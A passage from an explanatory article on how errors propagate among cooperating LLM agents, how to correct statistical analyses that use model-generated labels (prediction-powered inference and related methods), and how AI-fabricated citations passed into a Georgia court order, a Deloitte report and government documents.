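Assigning an agent the role of reviewer doesn't give it the more recent information it needs to recognise an outdated notice. The LangChain reviewer saw only what earlier agents had produced, and the CrewAI reviewer did not read the other workers' messages directly. In AutoGen's group chat, the reviewer could read the whole conversation, but that conversation already contained the notice.

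The experiment probably overstates how readily agents accept ordinary mistakes. An agent is supposed to follow its standing instructions, so the first agent's adoption of the notice mostly shows that it follows instructions. Adoption by the other agents is more informative because the notice reached them through another agent's work. But even for them, accepting an update about a data source is reasonable if nothing contradicts it.

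Where an error starts can matter as much as how the agents are connected. In the two star-shaped systems, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The graph has the same spectral radius wherever the error starts, so the threshold can't explain the difference. With one transmission rate for every link and almost no recovery, the spread model also predicts that a worker's error would eventually reach every agent. The difference suggests that coordinators often didn't pass on workers' errors, while workers readily accepted what the coordinator told them.

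Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder. When they intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps of a workflow, it had accumulated an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of erroneous material. A later intervention will almost inevitably find more of it, so these figures show how much there is to clean up and don't show whether the cleaning fails. (Their proposed remedy, which tracks the lineage of each claim, belongs with the records discussed later.)

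### Predicting damage from each agent's response

The spread model assumes errors spread at the same rate across every link. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how each agent responds to an error and combine the responses to predict the effect on the final output.

The researchers run a system twice on the same question, inserting an error in only one run and keeping everything else the same. Another model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs on four scales: factual errors, hallucinations (unsupported or invented content), faithfulness to sources, and irrelevance to the task. From these pairs of runs, they estimate how changes in earlier messages affect an agent's input, and how changes in that input affect its output.

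To predict the change at the end, they multiply the responses along each route from the error to the final output, then add up the routes. If three agents in a row each pass on half of a change, one-eighth of it reaches the end. In matrix form, with *W* describing how a change passes over one link, the sum is

*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ

where *L* is the length of the longest route and *I* covers changes that have not yet crossed a link. If agents send work back for revision, each new pass counts as a separate step. A one-way chain has routes of limited length, so this method can predict substantial spread where the threshold in Xie and colleagues' model gives zero.

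Yu and colleagues tested the method on six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. The agents ran on three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters. The rank correlation between predicted and measured susceptibility averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A regression from the inserted error to the final output that ignored the steps between averaged 0.47.

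The method is much better at ranking setups than at predicting the size of an error's effect. Its mean absolute error was 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. A developer can therefore use it to help decide which of several setups is most exposed to an error, but not to estimate the effect accurately.

The 0.84 also rests on scores from a model that was told which error the researchers had inserted and instructed to ignore that information. Having it may still have biased the scores toward larger changes where the error would be expected to cause them. Yu and colleagues later checked how well scoring models agreed with GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they used a different procedure, so that check doesn't validate the earlier scores. Susceptibility here means a change in content, and a final message can change a good deal and still give the right answer.

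### Errors everyone receives and errors one agent receives

The same experiments measured the accuracy of final answers, which shows the damage more clearly. The questions came from HotpotQA, which Shi and colleagues also used. Yu and colleagues put a factual error either in the input shared by the agents or in the input of only one.

An error in the shared input lowered average accuracy across the six workflows by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. In the letters example, a mistaken shared instruction to count injured pets would affect every agent's work in the same way. If one agent misreads one letter, the others may still be able to work from the letter itself or another agent's reading of it.

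The workflow also affected how much accuracy was lost. With the 14-billion-parameter model, an error in the shared input cut the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%, but the feedback loop's only from 34% to 28%. A developer who tested only with clean questions would therefore have chosen the mesh, the more fragile system. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost between 21 and 33 points in each of the six workflows when the shared input was wrong. This doesn't show that larger models are more susceptible to errors, because a more accurate system has more accuracy to lose.

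Yu and colleagues also used their measurements to choose which agent to help. Giving retrieved evidence to that agent raised accuracy by 19 points on average over giving none, and used 16% more tokens (the pieces of text that models process). Much of this gain probably came from having evidence at all, so comparisons with other placements are a better test of the choice of agent. Giving evidence to the agents at the start of the workflow instead used more tokens and produced lower accuracy with all three models. Giving it to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens as giving it only to the selected agent. Accuracy when only the selected agent had evidence was 4 points higher than when every agent had it with one model, 2 points lower with another, and considerably lower with the third.

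These tests used questions without inserted errors, so the 19 points measure an improvement in ordinary performance, not recovery from a spreading mistake. In a separate test, the researchers disabled some agents' instructions, then used their method to choose just one set to restore. This raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%. The result is encouraging, but an agent that produces nothing useful is easier to find than one that produces a plausible mistake.

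### Errors that shrink along a chain

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that models made on their own. The researchers ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten subjects ranging from the Roman Empire to machine learning. Each agent saw the original request and any earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split the answers into separate claims and gave each a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on reference facts and another model's judgement.

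The average score, where lower is better, fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. On this measure, errors died out instead of spreading, and the longer chains did better.

But factual accuracy also fell in the longer chains, from 78.9% to 76.9%. Jamshidi and colleagues explain this by tracking individual claims. From one agent to the next, 54.6% of the claims were corrected or became less dubious, and 7.3% got worse. Another 15.2% disappeared or were overcorrected, including cases where an agent distorted or removed a correct claim. An answer can score better on hallucination because it says less, but a user who needed the missing detail would be worse off. A single agent was 79.2% accurate, slightly higher than the end of the three-agent chain.

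A more serious problem with crediting the handoffs is that GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third and last. Each model's average score across the experiment exactly matches the average for that position. LLaMA may have scored better because it had earlier answers to improve on, or because it writes answers that score well on this measure. Running the models in every order would separate the two explanations. Until someone does, the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 is weak evidence that agents correct each other.

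### What carries over to natural errors in stronger systems

The evidence for spread and the evidence for attenuation come from different errors and different measures.

| Study | Error | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Outdated notice in the first agent's instructions | All agents adopted it in five of six frameworks |
| Yu and colleagues | Factual error in the shared input | Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points |
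| Yu and colleagues | Factual error in one agent's input | Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Models' own errors in three-agent chains | Hallucination score fell by 0.150, accuracy by 2 points |

The results are compatible. Agents tend to keep an error when it comes with authority or when everyone receives it, because they have little reason to doubt it. They seem better able to contain an error when other information in the system conflicts with it. Accepting an error also doesn't always damage the final answer, since all the agents might accept a false date that has no bearing on the question.

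Planting errors is useful because researchers know exactly what is wrong and can compare runs with and without the error. These tests measure how far an error spreads once it exists, but users also need to know how often errors arise. A system that makes a serious mistake in one run in a thousand and always passes it on may be safer than one that makes such a mistake in one run in ten and corrects half of them.

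A planted error can also be easier or harder to catch than a natural one. An official-looking notice is hard to question, but a changed date in a familiar story may be easy to notice, especially for a model trained on a wide range of text. Unlike most planted errors, natural errors are ones the receiving agent might have made too. If every agent runs on the same model, a mistake that seemed plausible to the sender will probably seem plausible to the receiver. Tests with planted errors could therefore make a team of identical agents look better at correcting errors than it is.

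Ganguly and colleagues' agents had at most 4 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues used only Qwen models. Both studies are too far from current frontier systems for their rates to apply directly. Stronger models may correct more errors, because they know more and can check more with tools. But their first answers are also right more often, which leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override. In the earlier calculation with the letters, a receiver that corrected 80% of errors and overrode only 2% of right answers would still add more errors than it removed if the sender was wrong less than 2.4% of the time.

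The structural findings are more likely to carry over than the numbers. Whatever model the agents run on, a wrong shared input removes the independent information they need to correct errors, and a coordinator's output reaches more agents than a worker's. The amount of damage depends on the agents. The company could estimate it for its own system by having people read a sample of letters and comparing the agents' decisions before and after each handoff. It would count corrected errors and overridden right decisions separately. The sample would need to include many letters that the first agent got right, because a test with only known errors can't show whether later agents override right decisions.

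## When model outputs become data for later analysis

Once the flags are in a table, the analyst can average them, compare them between products or use them in a regression, just like a column filled in by hand. This is appealing because, as *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* explains, accurate measurements are often too expensive or burdensome to collect in large numbers, while a model can supply a prediction for almost every case. But the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty assume that the column is correct, so they account for the limited number of letters but not for the model's errors.

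### Why more data doesn't help

Suppose the analyst treats the 2,000 letters as a sample of everything customers might send, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share that report an injury. If the formula's assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of samples. The flags give an interval of 8.0% to 10.5%, which excludes the true value of 5%. With 200,000 letters and the same error rates, the interval would shrink to between 9.1% and 9.4%. More letters reduce the effect of chance but don't lower the rate of false alarms, so the analyst would become more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

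Using predictions in place of real outcomes can also make a confidence interval too narrow, because predictions vary less. In *Methods for correcting inference based on outcomes predicted by machine learning*, Wang, McCormick and Leek (2020) simulated data in which an outcome depended on several variables, trained a model to predict it, and estimated how steeply the outcome rose with one of the variables. The real outcomes gave a slope of 3.87 with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.14. The predictions gave 3.7 with a standard error of 0.068, so their 95% interval runs from about 3.57 to 3.83 and excludes the 3.87 estimated from the real outcomes. Similarly, a model that predicts children's heights from their ages gives every ten-year-old the same height, so a line through the predictions looks more certain than a line through the real heights.

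Errors do more damage when they differ between the groups in a comparison. Suppose half of the complaint letters are about kitchen appliances and half are about garden tools, and 50 letters in each half report an injury. Letters about garden tools mention cutting and blades more often, so the model wrongly flags more of them as injury reports.

| | Letters | True injuries | Correct flags | False alarms | Flagged share |
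|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen appliances | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 19 | 6.4% |
| Garden tools | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 76 | 12.1% |

The totals are still 185 flags and 94.75% accuracy. But the analyst would now find that garden tools produce almost twice the share of injury letters, even though the true shares are equal. The difference would be more than four standard errors in a standard test.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels were right 90% of the time, but 95% confidence intervals from a regression using them contained the true value only 40% of the time. Egami and colleagues explain that using such labels directly is safe only if the errors are random and average zero at every value of the explanatory variables, such as the product in the letters example. They think this is rarely true in practice.

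### Correcting the count

All the remedies need some cases with both a prediction and a known true outcome. Wang and colleagues use these cases to fit a simple model of how the two are related. They then simulate plausible true outcomes for the remaining cases and run the analysis on them, repeating this many times to restore uncertainty that the predictions left out. However, the simple model has to describe the relationship well, and the later analysis can use only variables that the prediction model used.

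Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Zrnic and others proposed in 2023, avoids modelling the relationship. It treats the prediction model as a black box and estimates its average error directly. For an average such as the injury share, the estimate is

average prediction over all cases + average of (truth − prediction) over a random hand-labelled sample

In the letters example, the prediction is 1 if the model flags a letter and 0 if it doesn't, and the truth is 1 if the letter reports an injury and 0 if it doesn't. A clerk reads 400 letters chosen at random and finds that 20 report an injury. The model flagged 37 of the same 400. The average of truth minus prediction is (20 − 37)/400, or −4.25 percentage points. Adding this to the 9.25% gives 5%.

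The clerk's sample could have given 5% without the model, since 20 out of 400 is 5%, but only because the sample happens to mirror the whole batch. Suppose the clerk had drawn a few too many injury letters, so that the sample contained 24 injuries and 41 flags. The hand labels alone would then give 6%. The correction would still be −4.25 points and the estimate would still be 5%, because the model would have flagged the extra injury letters too.

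With other samples, the corrected estimate is worse than the hand labels alone. If the clerk found 20 injuries but happened to draw four extra false alarms, again for 41 flags, the correction would be −5.25 points and the estimate 4%, while the hand labels alone would give the correct 5%. Over many random samples, both methods average 5%. This holds however bad the model is, because its average error across such samples equals its average error in the batch.

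### When predictions add precision

The correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate may not be more precise than one from the hand labels alone. The hand-label estimate is uncertain because the number of injuries in the sample varies by chance, and the corrected estimate is uncertain because the number of model mistakes does too. The batch contains 100 injuries and 105 mistakes, so the two estimates are about equally uncertain.

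Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the predictions a weight λ. The estimate becomes

average truth in the sample + λ × (average prediction over all cases − average prediction in the sample)

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the weight as a way of moving between two methods. At λ = 0 the formula ignores the predictions, and at λ = 1 it is the full correction above. The most precise choice for the letters is the covariance of truth and flag (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the flags, which is 0.0404/0.0839, or about 0.48. (Angelopoulos and colleagues average the predictions over only the unread cases. Their formula then gives a weight of about 0.385 and the same estimate.)

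| Estimate from 400 hand-read letters | Standard error | 95% interval if the estimate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone (λ = 0) | 0.97 points | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 1.01 points | 3.0% to 7.0% |
| Weighted correction (λ = 0.48) | 0.75 points | 3.5% to 6.5% |

These figures are for the share in this batch. An estimate for future letters would be less certain, because the batch is only a sample of what customers might write.

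The weighted estimate is about as precise as one based on reading 590 letters without the model, so the flags spare the clerk from reading about 190 letters. That is a modest reduction for a model that is right almost 95% of the time. If the model made only ten false alarms instead of 95, the full correction would have a standard error of 0.45 points, less than half that of the hand labels alone.

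If the clerk read 400 of the 200,000 letters, the weighted estimate would have a standard error of about 0.84 points. Flagging another million letters would hardly change that, so a more precise estimate would require reading more letters. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning how many cases people need to label.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with the best weight and large samples, the method is never less precise than hand labels alone. But the analyst has to estimate the weight from the same hand-labelled sample, so the guarantee is weaker when the sample is small. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) uses a similar weight when it builds language profiles of residents from a language model's measurements of their messages. It gives the same reason for using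 one, which is that the ordinary correction removes the bias but doesn't guarantee a gain over the human data.

### Regressions and uneven samples

Egami and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for researchers who label documents and then run a regression on the labels. It replaces each label with a corrected value:

prediction + (truth − prediction)/π

Here π is the chance that people would pick the document for hand-labelling. The second part applies only to documents they did label.

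In the letters example, the clerk has a one in five chance of reading each letter, so the method multiplies any error the clerk finds by five. A letter keeps its flag value of 1 or 0 unless the clerk finds an error. A missed injury becomes 0 + 5 = 5, and a false alarm becomes 1 − 5 = −4. These values make no sense for individual letters, but each error the clerk finds also represents about four others in the unread letters. The clerk's sample had two missed injuries and 19 false alarms, so the corrected values add up to 185 + 10 − 95 = 100, or 5% of the letters.

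The analyst can then compare the corrected values for kitchen appliances and garden tools. The method corrects each letter separately, so the extra false alarms on garden tools no longer look like injuries, and the false difference averages to zero over repeated samples. The full method first improves the predictions with a second model trained on the hand labels. Egami and colleagues tested it on 18 datasets and report low bias and confidence intervals with proper coverage. Its typical error was similar to that of existing methods that offer no such guarantee.

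The chance of selection can differ between documents, as long as the researcher knows it and it is never zero. Using different chances can make the estimate much more precise when the category is rare. Suppose the clerk reads all 185 flagged letters and a random 215 of the 1,815 unflagged ones, again 400 letters in total. The 90 correct flags are then known exactly, so the only uncertainty is about the number of missed injuries. The standard error falls to about 0.43 points, lower than that of any estimate in the table. However, the sample would typically contain only one or two missed injuries, so a symmetrical interval around the estimate would be misleading.

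### How often model labels change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often researchers would reach a different conclusion if they used a model's labels instead of people's. The study used 37 labelling tasks from social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels.

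The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing the share of texts with a given label in two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They ran every test on the human labels and on each set of model labels for the same texts. A model's labels led to an error if they showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels didn't, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

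| Source of labels | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The rate of false differences is their share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference. The rates of missed and reversed differences are their shares of the remaining hypotheses. The overall risk gives the two groups of hypotheses equal weight.

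Larger models missed far fewer real differences than the smallest one, but they created false differences about as often. Random labels rarely created false differences, which suggests that the models' errors often depend on something that also differs between the groups, as in the garden tools example. In several tasks, model labels led to more wrong conclusions than equally accurate labels with errors the researchers had inserted at random.

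High accuracy did not reliably prevent errors in later analysis. In one task, some labels led to wrong conclusions half the time despite scoring 93% on weighted F1, a measure that combines how many of each category's texts a model finds with how often its labels are right. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

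A change from significant to not significant counts as an error even when the evidence has hardly changed, as when the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one.) The risk was highest near the 0.05 threshold for significance, where false differences appeared in close to 70% of cases. But errors were also common far from the threshold, so borderline results don't explain all of them.

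Someone who wanted a particular result could usually find it by trying different models and prompts. Among hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one 94.4% of the time, or 69.7% with only the seven best models. Much of this comes from the number of attempts. Seven models with five prompts each allow 35 tests, and 35 independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 83% of the time. A reader who sees only the chosen combination can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

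It is harder to say which choices protect an honest researcher from wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues ran a regression to find out what predicts a wrong conclusion. It explained only about 15% of the variation in errors, and prompt style accounted for less than 1% of that 15%. The researchers warn against relying on careful prompting, which seems sensible, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Rewording a prompt can change a particular result even if no style of prompt is better on average.

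All the models date from 2024 or 2025. Current ones probably make fewer labelling mistakes, so the 31% is a poor estimate of the risk of using them. The researchers also removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, and models may do worse on those. A better model makes fewer errors, but they may still fall unevenly across the groups a researcher wants to compare.

### How well the corrections worked

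Baumann and colleagues also added between 25 and 1,000 human labels to the analyses and compared ways of using them. Replacing the model's label with a human label wherever one existed left false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. Using 100 human labels alone reduced this to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference selects texts for hand-labelling by how likely the model is to be wrong, then applies a weighted correction. It reduced the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false differences substantially.

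The corrected analyses missed more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. Intervals that are too narrow make almost every difference look significant, whether or not it is real, so correcting them removes some true findings along with the false ones. The additional misses therefore don't mean that the corrections threw away good evidence.

With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used the models. This seems to conflict with the proof that a well-chosen weight never makes an estimate less precise. One possible reason is that the proof assumes large samples, in which the estimated weight is close to the best one. Baumann and colleagues also tested methods other than PPI++ itself. They found that strong models could still reduce the risk when researchers had very few human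 labels. For a company that can read 1,000 letters, their results suggest calculating an estimate from the hand labels first, then checking whether the model's labels improve it.

### What the correction depends on

The clerk must choose the letters at random, or at least know each letter's chance of being chosen. Suppose the clerk reads only the 185 flagged letters because those seem most worth checking. The average of truth minus prediction is then −95/185, or −51 percentage points, and the full correction gives an impossible injury share of −42%. A less extreme mistake, such as reading only the most recent letters, would give a figure that looks reasonable but is still wrong.

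The hand labels must also be right, because the correction moves the estimate to the share the clerk's labels would give on average. If the clerk overlooks one injury in ten, the corrected share will tend towards 4.5%. If the clerk can see the model's flags and accepts half of its mistakes, the corrected share is about 7.1%. Hiding the flags until the clerk has read the letters keeps the model's mistakes from influencing the labels. Where people disagree about what counts as an injury, the correction gives the share under the clerk's definition.

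A correction also belongs to the batch it came from. In the later year when only 1% of letters report an injury, the model flags 5.85%. Subtracting the old 4.25 points gives 1.6%, which is 60% too high. The analyst would do better to reuse the model's error rates, by solving for the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate)/(hit rate − false-alarm rate)

With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the formula gives (5.85 − 5)/85, or 1%. These two rates could have come from the seller's test, but the formula is only valid if they haven't changed since. Egami and colleagues avoid this assumption by sampling from the documents they want to study, so their method doesn't cover documents that aren't yet available when people do the labelling.

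### When nobody can supply the truth

Sometimes there is nothing to hand-label. Wang and colleagues give the example of genetic studies of Alzheimer's disease in young adults. The participants haven't developed the disease yet, so researchers use their older relatives to predict who will. The company would have a similar problem if it deleted the letters after the model flagged them.

The analyst can then calculate how the answer changes under different assumptions about the model's errors. If the hit rate is 90%, then 8.2% of the letters report an injury at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 1.5% do at a rate of 8%. At 9.25%, every flag could be a mistake. When a category is rare, even slight uncertainty about the false-alarm rate therefore makes the total very uncertain. A report could give the whole range with the assumptions behind it, and the committee could check whether its decision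 would be the same at both ends.

Running several models and prompts is another partial substitute. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting all the results instead of one. If five combinations give injury shares ranging from 4% to 12%, the committee knows the figure depends heavily on the choice of model and prompt. If all five give about 9%, the figure is stable, but they may all be wrongly flagging the same letters.

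## How people pass AI work on under their own authority

The committee receives a report with a colleague's name on it, but not the clerk's hand-read sample or the five prompts. It accepts the 9.25% mainly because it trusts the colleague. An AI output gains a person's authority whenever that person accepts it and puts a name or seal on it. The next reader, who may not know that AI was involved, then trusts the output as much as they trust the person.

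Trusting a report because of who signed it usually works well, since people who sign a report have normally worked on it and have something to lose if it is wrong. Language models weaken the first reason. Writing a plausible page with footnotes used to require reading at least some of the sources, so the page was evidence that someone had read them. A model can now produce such a page when nobody has read the sources, and readers can't tell this from the signature.

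### Other people's assessments as evidence

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues describe how judgements about an AI system pass between people. The premise of their theoretical Trustworthiness Assessment Model is that nobody can observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues. Primary cues come from the system itself, such as the results of a test the person ran. Secondary cues come from other people who have assessed the system, and include certificates, manuals, a colleague's recommendation, and the sight of a team that seems happy with the product.

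Secondary cues save a lot of work, and most people couldn't evaluate a system's technical documentation. But whoever provides a cue may be lying, mistaken or leaving something out. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a designer who tells a certification body only how accurate a system is. If the letter model's designer did this, the certifiers would not learn that about half of its flags are wrong.

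A cue also reflects its provider's standards. In another of their examples, Bob relies heavily on Alice's assessment of a system because he assumes she wants the same things from it as he does. If she doesn't, he may wrongly conclude it is trustworthy for him, even though Alice was honest and competent.

Readers take a signature on a report to mean that someone has checked the contents. The signature can therefore raise their trust in an AI output even if nobody assessed the output or the AI system. A certificate, another secondary cue, is at least presented as the result of an assessment of the system.

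For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 71 people across 12 organisations that build, sell or use language models. They similarly found that some customers accepted a supplier's AI products because they trusted the supplier, without considering how reliable the products were. An engineer at one supplier said that customers' trust in its older AI features carried over to its new generative ones.

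Some of these beliefs rested on other people's beliefs. Five product managers felt reassured because another company trusted the same service or supplier, or used a service of the same kind. One trusted their own company to have examined the model, and believed the company trusted the supplier to have built it well. If everyone reasons like this, perhaps nobody has examined the model. A product manager at a supplier described this happening during development, when people left problems for someone further down the line who never dealt with them.

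Balayn and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional contacts, so the study shows that these patterns exist but not how common they are. The size of the supply chains may help explain why the patterns persist. Each involved more than five organisations and at least twenty people, so hardly anyone could have assessed everybody they depended on.

### Who gets the credit and the blame

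People who pass on AI work risk their own reputation if readers hold them responsible for it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested how visible AI involvement affects trust in a human adviser.

In the experiment, 157 people played students planning their courses with an academic adviser. In half of the six versions, the student's choices were valid. In the others, the student chose a course that broke the rules, and the adviser didn't notice at first. The adviser either worked alone and later found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or worked with an assistant that monitored the plan automatically. Every version ended with a correct schedule, but participants had no way to check it.

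The table shows how willing participants were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No adviser error | Adviser error, later corrected | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser asks the AI to check | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The adviser's error lowered trust in the adviser on every measure. When no AI was involved, for example, the average rating of the adviser's trustworthiness fell from 85 to 64 out of 100. The type of AI involvement had no statistically significant effect on trust in the adviser or on how much the error lowered it. Participants didn't trust the AI assistant significantly more when it had caught an error than when there had been no error.

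Judging by the table, automatic monitoring may lessen the negative effect, but the groups had only 22 to 29 people each. The study had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of this kind and could easily have missed a smaller one. The finding that the AI earned no credit is also less surprising given that participants saw it work once, never saw it fail, and learned nothing about how it reached its answer.

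Kim and colleagues conclude from the trust ratings that people continue to hold the person they are dealing with responsible, but they didn't ask participants who was responsible. In their experiment, the AI checked a person's work, whereas the committee's colleague was supposed to check the AI's. Still, the result fits the committee's situation, since its members know the colleague and have no separate opinion of the model.

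### A court order in Georgia

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia reviewed a trial judge's order that relied on invented cases. A husband had obtained a divorce after notifying his wife only through a published notice. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her.

The husband's attorney filed a response citing cases that do not exist. The trial court then denied the wife's request in an order that relied on two of them. The attorney appears to have drafted the order. If so, the court relied on the attorney to have found real cases, and anyone who read the order would have relied on the court.

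The wife appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. In reply, the attorney ignored this and cited more cases, some invented and others irrelevant. The attorney also argued that the appeal judges couldn't review the trial court's findings of fact because the wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing.

That argument often works. Appeal courts presume that trial courts follow the law, and without a transcript they usually can't review decisions about evidence. This formal rule lets them rely on the trial court's work instead of retrying every case. The wife overcame the presumption by showing that neither of the cases cited in the order existed. If her side had not looked them up, the order would probably have stood. The Court of Appeals cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined the attorney $2,500, the maximum allowed.

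The judges made no finding about who or what put the invented cases into the order, and said they could only speculate that AI had written the attorney's brief. Their counts of bad citations are also inconsistent. One passage describes four in the brief and then 11 additional ones, which would make all 15 bad, but elsewhere, including in the reasons for the fine, the total is 11 out of 15. Both counts include real cases that were irrelevant to the point at issue.

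### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained how AI had introduced errors into the report.

At the end of the project, the team used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete a list of sources and draft citations in a standard style. It regarded both as publishing tasks and relied on the tools to change the form of the material without changing its content. Staff then reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

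The employment department relied on Deloitte. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but documents it released show that Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). Readers of the published report could rely on the reputations of both the department and Deloitte.

The errors came to light when an academic who studies welfare law checked the report's references. On 22 August a journalist passed the academic's concerns to the department. Among other things, the report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. She confirmed that they do not exist, although she had published blog posts with similar titles. Tadros and Karp (2025) found in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the revised version dropped more than a dozen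 nonexistent references and footnotes. The original had also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In its notice, the department mentioned "a small number of corrections". The report needed correcting again in February 2026.

The official accounts conflict in places. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors, but the employment department replied that Deloitte had apologised for them without ever saying that AI caused them. In its September letter, Deloitte described a review that missed some mistakes, but its chief executive admitted in an apology on 14 October that staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

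Press accounts also differ on the refund. iAfrica reports that Deloitte repaid $290,000 of the $440,000 it had charged, but Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) gives US$290,000 as the value of the whole A$439,000 contract. In its letter, the department asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. iAfrica probably mistook the contract's value in US dollars for the refund.

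Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. This could be true if, as it says, the team had real sources and the tools garbled them afterwards. However, someone with only the finished report can't tell a garbled source from one that never existed. The journalist also complained in the enquiry that the report had cited a real article, under the wrong title, to support a design principle, although the article argued against overly restrictive welfare conditions. Correcting the title would not fix this problem if the article doesn't support the principle.

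### Documents with a government's seal

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April (Nozulela, 2026, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*). The Cabinet relied on the communications department to have checked its draft, and the public could reasonably rely on the Cabinet. Neither approval seems to have involved looking up the references. News24 journalists looked them up and found that several of the academic journals cited were fictitious.

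African Insider (2026) reports that the department first maintained, as Deloitte had, that the problem did not affect the document's substance. On 26 April the minister, Solly Malatsi, abandoned that defence and withdrew the draft, saying the failure had damaged its integrity and credibility. The formal notice followed on 12 June, according to ITWeb (2026). The department's defence was probably weaker than Deloitte's. Deloitte could point to its analysis of computer code, which did not depend on academic references, while a policy draft usually relies more on published work.

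Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes the minister calling unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" for the invented sources, which is an inference about the cause. Counts of the invented sources differ. iAfrica cites a civil rights group's letter that identified at least six among 67 sources, or 9%, while DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) reports that at least 10% of the references to academic sources were fictitious. Both can be right if some of the 67 sources were not academic.

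ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had similar trouble with two reports published in October and November 2025. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, clicked on the links in the footnotes and found that many didn't work. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* cites the magazine *Der Spiegel*'s count of 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one report. That is 5.3%, slightly more than the "nearly five percent" in osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*. The researchers found strong signs that AI had made up some of the sources, although a dead link alone doesn't prove this, because websites change. The agency had not disclosed that it used AI.

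ENISA's reuse rules extend its authority to other documents that repeat its claims. The legal notice in its October threat report (ENISA, 2025) requires anyone who uses any part of the report to name ENISA as the source. This is ordinary good practice, but when a company repeats a claim and credits ENISA, the company's readers may never see the footnote that was supposed to support it.

### When an invented reference is cited again

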